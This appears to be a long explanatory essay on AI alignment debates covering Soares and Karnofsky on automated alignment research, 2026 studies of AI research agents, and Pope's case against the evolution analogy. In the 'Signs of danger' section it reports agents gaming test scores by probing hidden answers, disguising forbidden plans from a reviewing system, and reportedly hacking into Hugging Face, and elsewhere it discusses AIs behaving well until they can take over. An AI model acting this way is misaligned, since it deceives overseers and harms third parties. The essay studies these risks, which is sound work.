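dC/dt = (∂f/∂K)(dK/dt) + (∂f/∂R)(dR/dt)

If AI systems take over AI research, R could grow extremely fast, and capabilities would grow with it even if f stayed smooth. In episode 45 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Samuel Albanie, a co-author who worked mainly on the paper's section on assumptions, how people could test and correct anything at that pace. Filan gave the example of needing a new set of safety measures every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie answered that AIs would then have to do much of the safety work, and that development would have to stop if developers could not become confident enough about the next step.

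This makes the plan depend mainly on claim 3. Continuity gives developers a series of small steps at which they could notice a failure, but it doesn't ensure that they will have time to understand the failure or that they will agree to stop.

Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave his own view in an interview recorded on 4 December 2025. Robert Wiblin asked him whether the next generation of models might be unexpectedly capable or unexpectedly "evil". Shah thought an unexpected jump in capability "seems pretty unlikely", because AI development had been fairly smooth for long enough to judge. Developers had already trained models to reason at length before answering, one of the possible triggers listed in the 2022 breakdown. He thought AI might one day speed up its own development, but probably over years rather than months.

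He was less confident about how a model would tend to behave, because that depends on details of the last stages of its training, where a small change can have large effects. He therefore thought developers should test for bad tendencies before each release if their case for safety relies on the model not having them. This worry differs from Soares's because the change comes from training and doesn't require a leap in ability. But it means that smooth progress in capabilities doesn't guarantee smooth progress in alignment.

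In the full transcript from 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit that produces the podcast, Shah said he found no argument strong enough to make catastrophic misalignment the default expectation, though several made it plausible. He had taken much the same position against Yudkowsky in 2021. One reason he gave was that developers train AIs on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month. He expected this to teach AIs to grab rewards within that time, whereas a plan to take over the world requires a much longer-term goal. He allowed that the short-term habit might generalize into a long-term one.

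Shah also agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that AIs will at some point become strong enough to take over, and that alignment techniques developed before then will have to keep working afterward. An AI that knew where this point lay could behave well until it had passed it. Shah was hopeful because people can work on the underlying problems, such as overseeing a system smarter than its overseers, before AIs reach that point. He took little comfort from the good behavior of current models, which were not yet capable enough to pose the problems that worried him.

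## Soares and Karnofsky on automating alignment research

Albanie suggested that AIs could do much of the safety work once progress becomes very fast. This requires an AI that does such work well and is safe to use. Soares thought these two requirements were in deep tension. Holden Karnofsky disagreed, and in late 2022 the two tried to find the source of their disagreement by working through one imagined training run in detail.

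Karnofsky counted automating alignment research among his two biggest disagreements with Soares and Yudkowsky. The other was over how likely it is that a sharp left turn will leave AIs far more capable than the people supervising them. The exchange therefore addresses the claim that alignment lags behind capabilities separately from the question of how suddenly capabilities arrive.

### What both men accepted

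Ngo and Yudkowsky had already argued about whether an AI could do science without dangerous planning, but they had not settled on a particular way of training it. Karnofsky and Soares began by agreeing on what would make an AI dangerous. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Soares reviewed in full, defines an AI as dangerous if it is powerful enough to disempower humans, pursues convergent instrumental subgoals, and does not reliably avoid "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions", such as deploying a bioweapon.

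This is a low bar for safety, since the AI doesn't have to share human values or accept shutdown in every strange situation. But Karnofsky could not state a simple rule for which actions are obviously dangerous. For example, developing a poisonous chemical may be reckless, but it can be sensible if the chemical has other uses. He accepted that it might be hard to keep an AI avoiding obviously dangerous actions under distribution shift.

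They also agreed that training would probably end badly if developers pushed AIs to do creative things that humans can't and mostly rewarded results. Such training favors instrumental subgoals. It also teaches the AI to avoid only what its overseers would recognize as dangerous and punish, so its restraint may disappear once they can no longer catch or stop it.

Karnofsky hoped a gentler method could produce an AI capable of original alignment research, but Soares thought most people who hoped for this had not faced the difficulty.

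### The imagined training run

Karnofsky chose an example he considered simple and unusually safe. Developers train a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 to predict text. Both men assumed, for the sake of argument, that this gives the model the raw ability to replace today's best alignment researchers. The developers then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning, rewarding the behavior they want, to make the model act exactly like a particular researcher, whom the summary calls Alice.

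Karnofsky and Soares agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe. Like everyone, she pursues instrumental subgoals to some extent, but she would never deploy a bioweapon. They disagreed about whether a model trained to imitate her would still copy her restraint when it faced research problems and insights unlike any in its training.

Karnofsky thought that if this method had at least a 20 percent chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, developers might get lucky with more realistic methods that resembled it. If the chance was 10 percent or less, he thought they would need big advances in interpretability, in ways for AIs to check each other, or in training itself.

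### Why research skill might come before restraint

Soares pictured the model as a changing collection of small parts that each match a pattern. Training gives more weight to the parts that predict well. Early on, these parts capture shallow facts, such as that Alice's favorite color is blue, or that she moves on to another neuron in a network when she finishes examining one.

Shallow facts stop helping once Alice has decoded every neuron and has to work out how they fit together, with no plan to follow. Soares thought there were then only two possibilities. The model may have learned the general habits behind her choices, which are instrumental subgoals such as asking what the work is for, finding and removing obstacles, and gaining knowledge that will be useful later. Otherwise the model "ambles around", perhaps decoding the first neuron again or writing at length without making progress,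 and is harmless but useless.

Of these habits, reflection worried Soares most. A commenter on the summary gave an example from mathematics. After spending weeks trying to prove a statement that turned out to be false, the commenter had to ask what purpose the proof was meant to serve and how else to achieve it. The same habit is risky when an AI applies it to its own instructions. An AI told to work out corrigibility might find that the original definition is impossible to satisfy, ask how else it can get what it wants, and discover a loophole where its goal differs from the intended one. As in his 2022 post, Soares assumed only that the AI would develop new concepts, as people often do in research, not that it would rewrite its own code.

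He then argued that a model learns these habits well before it learns robust restraint. Training data contains many examples of people gaining knowledge and overcoming obstacles, but far fewer that would teach restraint as thoroughly. Alice's ordinary good conduct is also weak evidence of what she wants. If she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she still wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a bad way to achieve that goal.

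The summary has no formula for this, but Bayes' rule makes the point clear. Let b be everything the training data shows Alice doing. The odds between two explanations of her behavior are

P(decent | b) / P(paperclips | b) = [P(b | decent) / P(b | paperclips)] × [P(decent) / P(paperclips)]

If both explanations predict b equally well, the first factor on the right is 1 and the data doesn't change the odds. Soares's argument works even if the model settles on something less odd than paperclips. For example, he suggested that it might see Alice as somewhat inconsistent, do some slightly bad philosophy, and conclude that she is fundamentally selfish. He admitted that this example was implausible and only illustrated the type of error.

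Soares had argued earlier that experience corrects faulty skills but not faulty goals, and he also applied this argument to restraint. Restraint gets in the way of most goals, so the AI keeps having reasons to find actions that respect the letter of what it learned but not the spirit.

In his comments on Karnofsky's draft, Soares had compared this to training an AI not to notice that the Earth is round. The AI learns about shadows, maps and trigonometry for other reasons, and one day it combines them and works out that the Earth is round. Its developers cannot train against trigonometry without ruining its abilities. He thought an AI trained not to deceive people would likewise find ways of looking at a situation that its training hadn't covered, because the advantages of deception are a fact about the world.

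If all this is right, the model becomes useful and dangerous before it becomes safe. Karnofsky agreed that in that case nobody had an obvious fix, and that the situation would be very bad if several developers were racing to use such methods.

Alice shows that good research and restraint can go together. Soares argues that a model trained to imitate her will learn to do good research much sooner than it learns restraint, but neither he nor Karnofsky had measurements of how quickly models learn each.

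### Karnofsky's doubts and the source of Soares's confidence

Karnofsky doubted that restraint is so hard for an AI to learn. It would only have to avoid egregiously awful actions, and he thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach that.

He also doubted that alignment research requires so much reflection. He could imagine an AI that was dumb in many ways and didn't reconsider its aims much, but did arbitrarily good alignment research. He thought this might be the more important crux. If he came to share Soares's view of research, he would expect the AI to end up in much stranger situations and would find robust restraint far less plausible.

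Soares was about 85 percent confident in his position. Karnofsky could imagine someone reaching about 70 percent after thinking about it in much more detail, but he was not that confident himself. Soares added that his much higher confidence in catastrophe also came from other ways he thought things could go wrong.

When Karnofsky asked where the 85 percent came from, Soares described an imaginary game. In it, Soares proposes a way for the AI to do something terrible after training. Karnofsky names a situation in the training data in which the AI would have been penalized for thinking that way. Soares answers with a subtler failure, or with a shallower lesson the AI could have learned from the same data. Soares wins if Karnofsky has to invent exotic training data. Karnofsky wins if Soares can only continue by giving the AI unnatural concepts, or if the failures come so late that the AI could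 carry out a pivotal act first.

Soares had played both sides of the game in his head and expected to win. He admitted it is tricky because the players make everything up and find it hard to agree on whose story is less believable. The summary doesn't include a round of the game, but one reader played both sides in the comments, starting with an AI that kills researchers who work on AI capabilities. The defender replied that Alice's writings rule this out, and the attacker moved on to a company whose bureaucracy is so opaque that nobody in it feels responsible for the deaths. The reader ended up slightly closer to Karnofsky but thought a more expert attacker might have won.

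People can sharpen an intuition by playing against themselves, but this gives others little reason to share it. Karnofsky did not defer to Soares, partly because he had discussed related questions with machine learning researchers, including Christiano. He thought they understood the intuition and rejected it, though he was not at all confident that he had read them correctly. He found the argument much more reasonable than the earlier arguments about coherence, and it gave him a new reason to worry about training that looks harmless.

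### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, later reviewed the exchange. By then OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had shown that reinforcement learning could add a lot to a model, and she did not see why Karnofsky expected a small amount of it to be enough.

She broadly shared Soares's concern. Like him, she saw agency as an attractor, and she thought the behavior needed to identify human values might be rare in the data.

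Kosoy's main criticism was that both of Karnofsky's doubts rely on the imitation being bad. She said that in some situations she would think it right to build nanobots to take over the world, but she had never been in one. A good enough imitation of her would therefore build them in some situations, even though alignment researchers never have, and its safety would depend on how accurately it had learned which situations those were. She also thought that plenty of real people would abuse unlimited power, so even an accurate imitation of a human is not necessarily safe. Soares and Karnofsky had both accepted that it would be, and her argument challenges this at least for people less decent than Alice.

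Kosoy thought that even purely mental work takes planning and reflection, and reported that her own work on alignment had led her to reflect a lot on her values. Her experience is evidence that research leads to reflection, but not that reflection is dangerous. She concluded that it was unclear whether an imitation could be good enough to be useful without being too good to be safe. She thought that neither side had a decisive case, but that ignoring the danger would be deeply unwise.

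### A test for Soares

Karnofsky proposed that Soares should become less confident if an AI, or an easily identified group of AIs, were the top contributor to an alignment paper about as impressive as the 20th percentile of a list Karnofsky gave. The list included ARC's report on ELK and several interpretability papers. The AI would have to come from training fairly similar to what was used at the time, and it would have to either seem silly in important ways or show few signs of reflecting on its goals. Everyone would also have to still be alive. The paper should show that the AI could push past the research frontier and had not relied on a trick.

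Karnofsky also said he would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, while nothing comparable appeared in alignment. He could not design a similar test for restraint, because Soares expected restraint to fail only in exotic situations.

Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he considered much well-regarded alignment work obviously hopeless. Karnofsky expected that if an AI's paper impressed him but not Soares, each would think events supported his own side.

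### How far AIs had come by late 2026

The nearest thing to a pass came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents an open alignment problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered,

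PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

where w is the weak model's score, c is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers, and s is its score after training with the weak model's help. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results, and reached 0.97 in five more days at a cost of about $18,000.

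The new methods came mainly from the agents, but people had chosen the problem and the measure and had given each agent a different rough direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a larger Claude model with production training, the gain was no larger than chance could explain. They suspected they had not applied the method well.

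*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this work to ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of them, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed the training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

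In both studies the agents could tell from a score which attempts had worked. Soares's argument is about research without such a guide, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 for model use, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. One question, from staff at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them.

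The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When experiments failed or reviews were bad, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, and neither started again with a new approach.

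This looks a lot like the ambling around that Soares predicted for an AI without strong instrumental habits. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although GPT-5.6 Sol used up the same budget in just over two days when the researchers repeated one of the experiments. The result fits Karnofsky's view too, which requires only that some future AI do good research without dangerous reflection. An AI that succeeds would separate the two views. Two papers are also a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work.

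AIs are improving quickly at designing experiments, which is one part of research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same eight AI research problems and had a fixed coding agent run the experiments they designed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

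An automated review of 540 of the models' final submissions found no components new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this does not show that the models were less inventive than people. The benchmark also does not test the choice of problem. On four of the tasks, hiding the scoring method roughly halved the efficiency of the two models tested, but with so few tasks the drop could have been chance.

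Choosing what to work on still seems harder for AIs. *rTaste* (2026) found agents better at taking a paper's obvious next steps than at moving beyond it. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with the choices of human authors working from the same literature. Even the best idea for each paper fully matched only 16 percent of the checklist items about the research gap and 12 percent of those about the method. An idea can differ from the human one and still be good. According to Infobae's *OpenAI emplea en los trabajos sobre la seguridad de la IA* (2026), by September OpenAI had an automated research intern that could do well-defined tasks lasting several days, but people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

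In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and thinks experiments are the most obvious fit for current AIs. The Anthropic agents may already meet Karnofsky's standard in experimental work. None of these studies shows an AI leading the conceptual work that Soares had in mind, so the test has not clearly changed either man's position.

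### Signs of danger

The AIs in these studies also had much more reinforcement learning than Karnofsky's ten episodes, and the training often rewarded results. Both men thought such training was riskier. If one of these models did safe and original research, it would therefore be stronger evidence against Soares than Karnofsky had asked for, but bad behavior would be weaker evidence against Karnofsky's gentler method.

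Some agents have misbehaved. In the April experiment, agents worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. None of the researchers had foreseen this or the agents' other tricks. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including eight in which an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system reviewing it. Infobae also reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and that they later posted on an obscure German wiki forum to coordinate during a search task. Kirgis and colleagues looked for significant reward hacking but found none.

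These agents were removing obstacles to tasks that people had given them. No one reported the kind of reflection Soares predicted, in which an agent reconsiders its goals and adopts new ones. The incidents are better evidence against Karnofsky's hope that restraint is easy to learn, since breaking into another company's systems is obviously unintended and the situation was not especially exotic.

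Even an AI with no hidden aims could do harm as an alignment researcher. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of judgments that people are systematically bad at checking. Training on human approval would leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. An impressive paper of the kind Karnofsky asked for could therefore still be wrong.

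They also worry about how researchers combine results. Suppose each of five safety tests has a 20 percent chance of passing a misaligned model. If the tests are independent, the model passes all five about 0.03 percent of the time. If the tests share a mistaken assumption and always fail together, it passes all five 20 percent of the time, about 600 times as often as researchers would estimate if they treated the tests as independent.

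## Pope's case against the evolution analogy, and the replies

Soares called human evolution his central analogy, and Ngo and Christiano had both questioned how well it fits AI. In April 2023 Pope went further and argued that nobody should cite evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will develop. His premises were that we understand why human capabilities rose sharply and that this cause is absent from AI development. He concluded that, if both are true, the human jump is no evidence of whether AI capabilities will jump too.

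That September, the essay won one of two $50,000 first prizes in Open Philanthropy's contest for arguments that might change its views on AI. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) wrote that the judges had chosen from 135 entries and did not endorse every argument in the winning ones. Schukraft also told a reader that the winning entries together had not moved the judges' views "a ton". But the prize made the essay prominent enough that Mowshowitz and Kulveit both published replies within ten days.

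### What culture changed

Pope begins with an animal species that has no culture. Each generation learns throughout its life, and what it learned is lost when it dies. Natural selection slightly changes the mix of genes, and the next generation starts learning from scratch. Humans, by contrast, pass some of their knowledge on to their children. Pope compares this to giving the next AI model better training data.

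Pope used rough numbers to estimate the difference in speed. Suppose a brain makes two learning updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of its culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

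The calculation depends on a quantity that Pope does not name. Written out in full, culture's advantage is

A = uTf / k

where u is the number of brain updates per second, T is the length of a generation in seconds, f is the share of learning that lasts, and k is the number of brain updates that add as much useful information as one generation of selection. Pope in effect sets k to 1. He thinks a brain update is probably worth more than a step of selection, which would make k smaller and the advantage larger. But k could also be much larger than 1, because a generation of selection draws on the lives and deaths of a whole population and a brain update draws on half a second of one person's experience. The value of f is also a guess. Still, with the other numbers fixed, k would have to exceed 100,000 before culture lost its lead, so the conclusion that culture is faster seems fairly safe.

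The timing is harder to explain. With 20-year generations, a 100,000-fold advantage means that culture adds in one generation what selection would add in two million years. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. For most of the species' history, culture must have accumulated far more slowly than Pope's figure implies.

A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Pope's essay raised a related problem. Humans pulled ahead of their close relatives in one jump, and farming societies pulled ahead of other human groups in another. Pope's account could explain the first jump, but the commenter suspected that the second had more to do with general facts about human intelligence. If so, something similar could happen with AI.

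### What set it off

Kulveit disputed the first premise, that we understand the cause. He thought Pope's account of evolutionary history was somewhere between speculative and wrong, because animals could pass on what they had learned long before humans took off. For example, many young animals imitate their parents. In some areas of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, which suggested to Kulveit that monkeys have a large capacity for imitation learning. If animals already had a way around the genetic bottleneck, he found it suspicious that such a large gain was still available to humans.

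Pope answered that these other channels are saturated. Each generation of monkeys passes on about as much as the one before, which gives the young a head start that never grows. If selection adds g units of useful information per generation, then after n generations the species has

I(n) = gn + c

where c is the fixed amount that parents pass on. Human culture keeps adding to what earlier generations knew, so

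I(n) = gn + hn

and h can be far larger than g. One commenter supported Pope with the case of the Neanderthals, whose stone tools, by the commenter's account, hardly changed in half a million years. The technology of *Homo sapiens* kept accelerating.

This is a good answer to the examples of imitation and teaching, since no other species has built up technology in this way. But it doesn't explain why h rose so far above zero in only one species. Kulveit replied that animals could pass on much more through imitation than they do, so a lack of capacity can't be what held them back. He thought culture might have begun with something more like a piece of code than a larger flow of data. In his toy example, an ancestor who exactly repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises its fitness by 50 percent. The ancestors' brains could have held the string all along, but they get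 no benefit until one of them finds it by chance.

Symbolic language may have been a discovery of this kind. Kulveit compared it to a modem, which lets an old telephone line carry far more data without any change to the wire. He also warned against inferring the cause from modern humans. Their unusual ability to absorb culture could have evolved afterwards, over some ten thousand generations of selection in a world shaped by culture. Similarly, chihuahuas differ from wolves because of later selection, not because their ancestors had a hidden surplus of harmlessness.

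Pope said he had claimed that a large unused resource is necessary for a jump like the one humans made, though other conditions may be necessary too. He had not been trying to explain why humans in particular made it. Kulveit thought this version of the claim was more likely to be true but less informative about AI, because almost anything might count as an unused resource.

Kulveit was right about the first premise. Neither he nor Pope could say what set off cumulative culture, and a discovery like the one in Kulveit's example could cause a jump with little warning. Kulveit did not predict that AI will make such a jump, and he shared Pope's distrust of strong conclusions drawn from human evolution. But if Pope's weaker claim is true, AI could make a jump as large as the human one only if AI development has a very large reserve of wasted learning.

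### Whether AI development wastes learning in the same way

Pope thought the evolution analogy does not hold for AI. Each brain that evolution produced went through billions of learning steps, and the results were lost when the animal died. AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run and keep the result. They tune the process on small models first. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

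Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, which wastes the computing power they spent on the old ones. Pope replied that each leading model uses several times as much as the last, so there is little to recover. Suppose the factor is ten. All the earlier models together then used

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1000 + … = 1/9

of what the new one uses, and perfect reuse would add about 11 percent.

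Researchers have also tried training methods with an outer and an inner learning process. One, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computation for the inner process as for the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation. Pope took this as evidence that developers have no reason to build anything with evolution's billion-to-one ratio of inner to outer computation.

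To repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, he wrote, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an inner optimizer whose own loss function does not mention human values.
2. Give it about a billion times as much optimization power as the outer optimizer.
3. Let it run without any supervision or limits from the outer optimizer.

In humans, the inner optimizer is the brain's learning process. Its reward signals do not measure genetic fitness, and natural selection does not correct the process when a person starts learning the wrong things.

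Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, asked why Pope's three conditions should be necessary. He argued that an inner optimizer that arose by accident would be just as dangerous, that it would only need to be better than the outer one at whatever mattered, and that supervision could exist but be too weak. He noted that natural selection does limit culture, since celibate religious communities never grew very large, but that this has not kept culture aligned with fitness. Pope answered that his conditions were for a jump with the same cause as the human one, not for sharp left turns in general. Mowshowitz admitted that he had missed this distinction. The list therefore shows how much AI training differs from evolution, but a developer who avoids all three conditions could still face a sharp left turn with a different cause.

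Another commenter argued that the conditions already hold for the industry as a whole, if not for a single developer. Each company's training run is then an inner optimizer, and the outer optimizer is the slow process by which successful methods attract imitators and funding. Pope replied that no company will suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than its rivals. The commenter had not suggested this, and had named more plausible ways for one training run to pull ahead, such as a better algorithm. Pope agreed that such causes were more likely, but his essay was not about them.

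The most serious challenge to the second premise is that models do not retain what they work out in a conversation. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat and checking whether the explanation had carried over. It would not have, because the conversation does not change the model's parameters. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post made the same objection in more detail. A person who proves a theorem can tell others, who can then use it without repeating the proof, but a language model that proves one loses it when the conversation ends. If developers train on the proof, the model becomes more likely to produce similar proofs, but it may still be unable to apply the theorem freely. As evidence, the commenter cited the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A".

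Others replied that people have the same trouble. One said they had to practice flashcards in both directions to learn definitions properly. Another pointed out that models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, and that developers can make new conclusions permanent by training the model on them or storing them for it to look up.

These replies weaken the evidence from the reversal curse, but AI systems still lose what they learn in conversations, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Pope's second premise is therefore less secure than his comparison of training runs suggests. Nobody in the exchange estimated how much useful learning is lost this way. It may be much less than was lost in evolution, and developers could recover it gradually. A later commenter asked Pope whether training models to reason at length before answering had moved him back towards the analogy,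 since such training, like evolution, puts a long inner process inside a slower outer one.

### How much evidence an explained jump provides

Pope illustrated his conclusion with an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc, whose cars sometimes explode. They explode because the insane space clowns who run the company use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing from this about whether their own cars will explode, because they do not use landmines.

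Mowshowitz thought that even in this example, if such a company had come to dominate the car market, that would be some evidence about whether people can trust companies to avoid obvious dangers. He objected that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since past causes rarely match present ones exactly. He also argued that if civilization had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, it would be crazy not to find this reassuring about AI. He concluded that the actual history must be at least slightly worrying.

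Pope answered in terms of probabilities. Let J be the human jump, and let G be the claim that something general about optimization causes such jumps, in AI as well as in evolution. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | J) / P(not G | J) = [P(J | G) / P(J | not G)] × [P(G) / P(not G)]

Pope took Soares to believe that the jump would be almost certain if G were true and almost impossible if G were false, which would make the jump very strong evidence for G. Pope thought culture would have produced the jump in either case. On that view, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the jump does not change the odds of G. For the same reason, he found Mowshowitz's alternative history close to impossible, and said that living in such a world would break almost all his models of how optimizers gain capabilities.

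Pope's reasoning is valid, but it requires him to be almost certain of the cause. Suppose the probability is q that something peculiar to evolution would have produced the jump even if G were false, and that the jump was certain if G is true. The first factor is then 1/q. A person who began by giving G a 10 percent chance should end at the following figures:

| q | Probability of G after considering the human jump |
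|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 36% |

Kulveit's doubts about the origin of culture are reasons to choose a lower q. Mowshowitz was therefore right that the human jump is some evidence, unless q is exactly 1. Pope was right that the jump becomes weak evidence once there is a good explanation for it that does not carry over to AI. His title claims that evolution provides no evidence, which is more than his argument supports.

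Pope accepted that evolution and AI development share some causes. In both, for example, more optimization brings more progress. But he argued that in AI this predicts the current trend will continue, while in evolution, once culture is added, it predicts a sudden leap. A person can therefore learn from human history that more optimization brings more progress without becoming more worried about AI. Mowshowitz conceded that if the human jump was bound to happen, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms directly. He thought they cite it because most people don't find those mechanisms obvious until they see an example.

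Pope also asked why, without the analogy, anyone should take seriously the idea that AI will suddenly become general just as all alignment techniques fail. But Soares's argument that experience corrects beliefs and plans but not goals does not depend on human history. It supports the claim that alignment will lag behind capabilities, though not the claim that AI will suddenly become general. Byrnes later began his reply to Pope, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, by discussing autonomous learning.

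### Two other routes to a fast takeoff

Pope still thought a fast takeoff was possible. AIs might contribute to AI capabilities research, and progress could speed up sharply once they contributed more than people did. They might also seek out training data that gives them new abilities. For example, an AI trying to improve at bioengineering could gather and analyze biological data much faster than human scientists do.

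He expected either route to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly release an optimizer many orders of magnitude faster than any before it. He also thought developers could study both routes in advance on existing systems, and he expected the gains to be less general. Humans became capable in many domains by extending their knowledge to one domain after another, largely through science, so he saw no reason to expect AI to become more general without new data to match.

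Mowshowitz thought both routes looked a lot like culture, with AIs that improve AI resembling people working out how to teach others, and AIs that collect training data resembling people preparing lessons for their children. He argued that if culture is what made humans general, that is a reason to expect AIs to become more general too. He also expected a large speedup from many fast copies of an AI that could do research as well as a person. Industrial civilization lasted centuries and the information age decades, but he thought the step to vast superintelligence might take a few years at most, which seemed to him "a sharp enough left turn".

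Pope replied that a sharp left turn requires both a fast takeoff and a failure of existing alignment. Mowshowitz answered that he expects alignment to break under every known technique if capabilities grow enough. Their disagreement had shifted from the speed of capability gains to whether alignment would survive them, which the comparison with evolution could not settle.

### Whether alignment techniques survive new advances

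Pope drew his own evidence on alignment from machine learning. He listed eight alignment techniques, including training on human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites its texts and then trains on them. He also listed eleven recent advances in capabilities. Some made training more efficient, one let models look up stored documents, and another replaced a central part of the standard network design. He predicted no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 possible pairings of a technique with an advance.

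Pope did expect advances to interfere somewhat with alignment techniques. For example, giving a model a way to look up documents would probably upset the settings used for training on human feedback, and developers would have to find new ones. He thought ordinary engineering could deal with this, especially since researchers had not tried to make the eleven advances compatible with alignment techniques. He made an exception for interpretability, because a tool for reading one kind of network may not work on another. He suggested choosing a technique and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance made the technique less effective, but he gave no results from such a test.

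Mowshowitz considered it somewhat good news that alignment techniques had survived so far, since they might not have. But he said Pope was ignoring the reason to expect failure, which is that future systems will be much more capable. Pope answered that he had claimed only that if AIs do capabilities research much as people do, that research will not by itself break alignment, although something else might. Mowshowitz apologized for reading the claim too broadly, but asked why Pope would stress that the techniques already generalize if he did not expect them to keep generalizing.

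Both points are fair. The list is useful evidence about whether changes to network design and training disturb alignment, but little evidence about a model that understands its own training and can act on that understanding, because none of the eleven advances had produced such a model.

Pope thought the second route, in which AIs refine their own training data, was riskier because a model's values come mostly from its data, and an AI that keeps changing its data could drift away from human values. He still considered the risk manageable, because developers already train on a huge variety of internet text, and current techniques would not work if a small part of it could easily ruin alignment. He was less sure what happens when models train on the outputs of earlier models for many rounds.

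In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, Pope described how such a loop could raise capabilities. Developers train a model on some data, draw many samples from it, use a classifier to pick out the best ones, and train a new model on those. They can repeat this for as long as the classifier's scores reflect real quality. In chess the rules determine who won, and a computer can check a mathematical proof, so the loop can improve models a great deal in those domains. Pope thought most important domains were different, because nobody has an easy and reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better. In such domains, he expected the scores to eventually stop tracking quality and progress to stall.

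Mowshowitz saw a danger in the same process because each model learns to score well with C, including by exploiting C's mistakes. He expected those mistakes to grow over many rounds. This matters more for alignment than for skill, because experience reveals a bad design but may not reveal that C misjudged a model's conduct.

Apart from the dispute over whether humans are misaligned with evolution, the two disagreed about what human behavior shows. Pope argued that every brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so people today are a new training run on different data, not a system that evolution trained in one environment and then moved to another. On this view, it is no surprise that they behave differently from their ancestors, and human history is not an example of trained values failing in a new situation.

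Mowshowitz accepted the description but did not find it comforting. He argued that if a system's values depend so heavily on the details of its training, developers should expect different values each time they train a more capable system on new data with new methods. This baffled Pope, who could not see where else a system's alignment would come from. Pope is right that developers, unlike natural selection, can choose the training data with the result in mind. But they would have to choose well for every new model, including models trained on data that other models wrote.

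## The dispute over whether evolution succeeded in aligning humans

Pope and Mowshowitz argued mainly about how suddenly human capabilities rose, but the evolution analogy also concerns goals. Soares had taken the invention of condoms as a sign that humans are not aligned with genetic fitness, while Cannell, Sotala and Grace each thought humans had turned out much closer to what evolution selected for. Both sides were looking at the same facts, that people use contraception on a large scale and that there are about eight billion people.

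### Whether people try to maximize their fitness

Soares wrote *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) because people kept challenging this half of the analogy, and he thought they were conflating separate claims. One, which he hoped was uncontroversial, is that humans do not literally optimize for fitness and often trade it off against other things. He expected more argument about another claim, that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way humans care about fitness.

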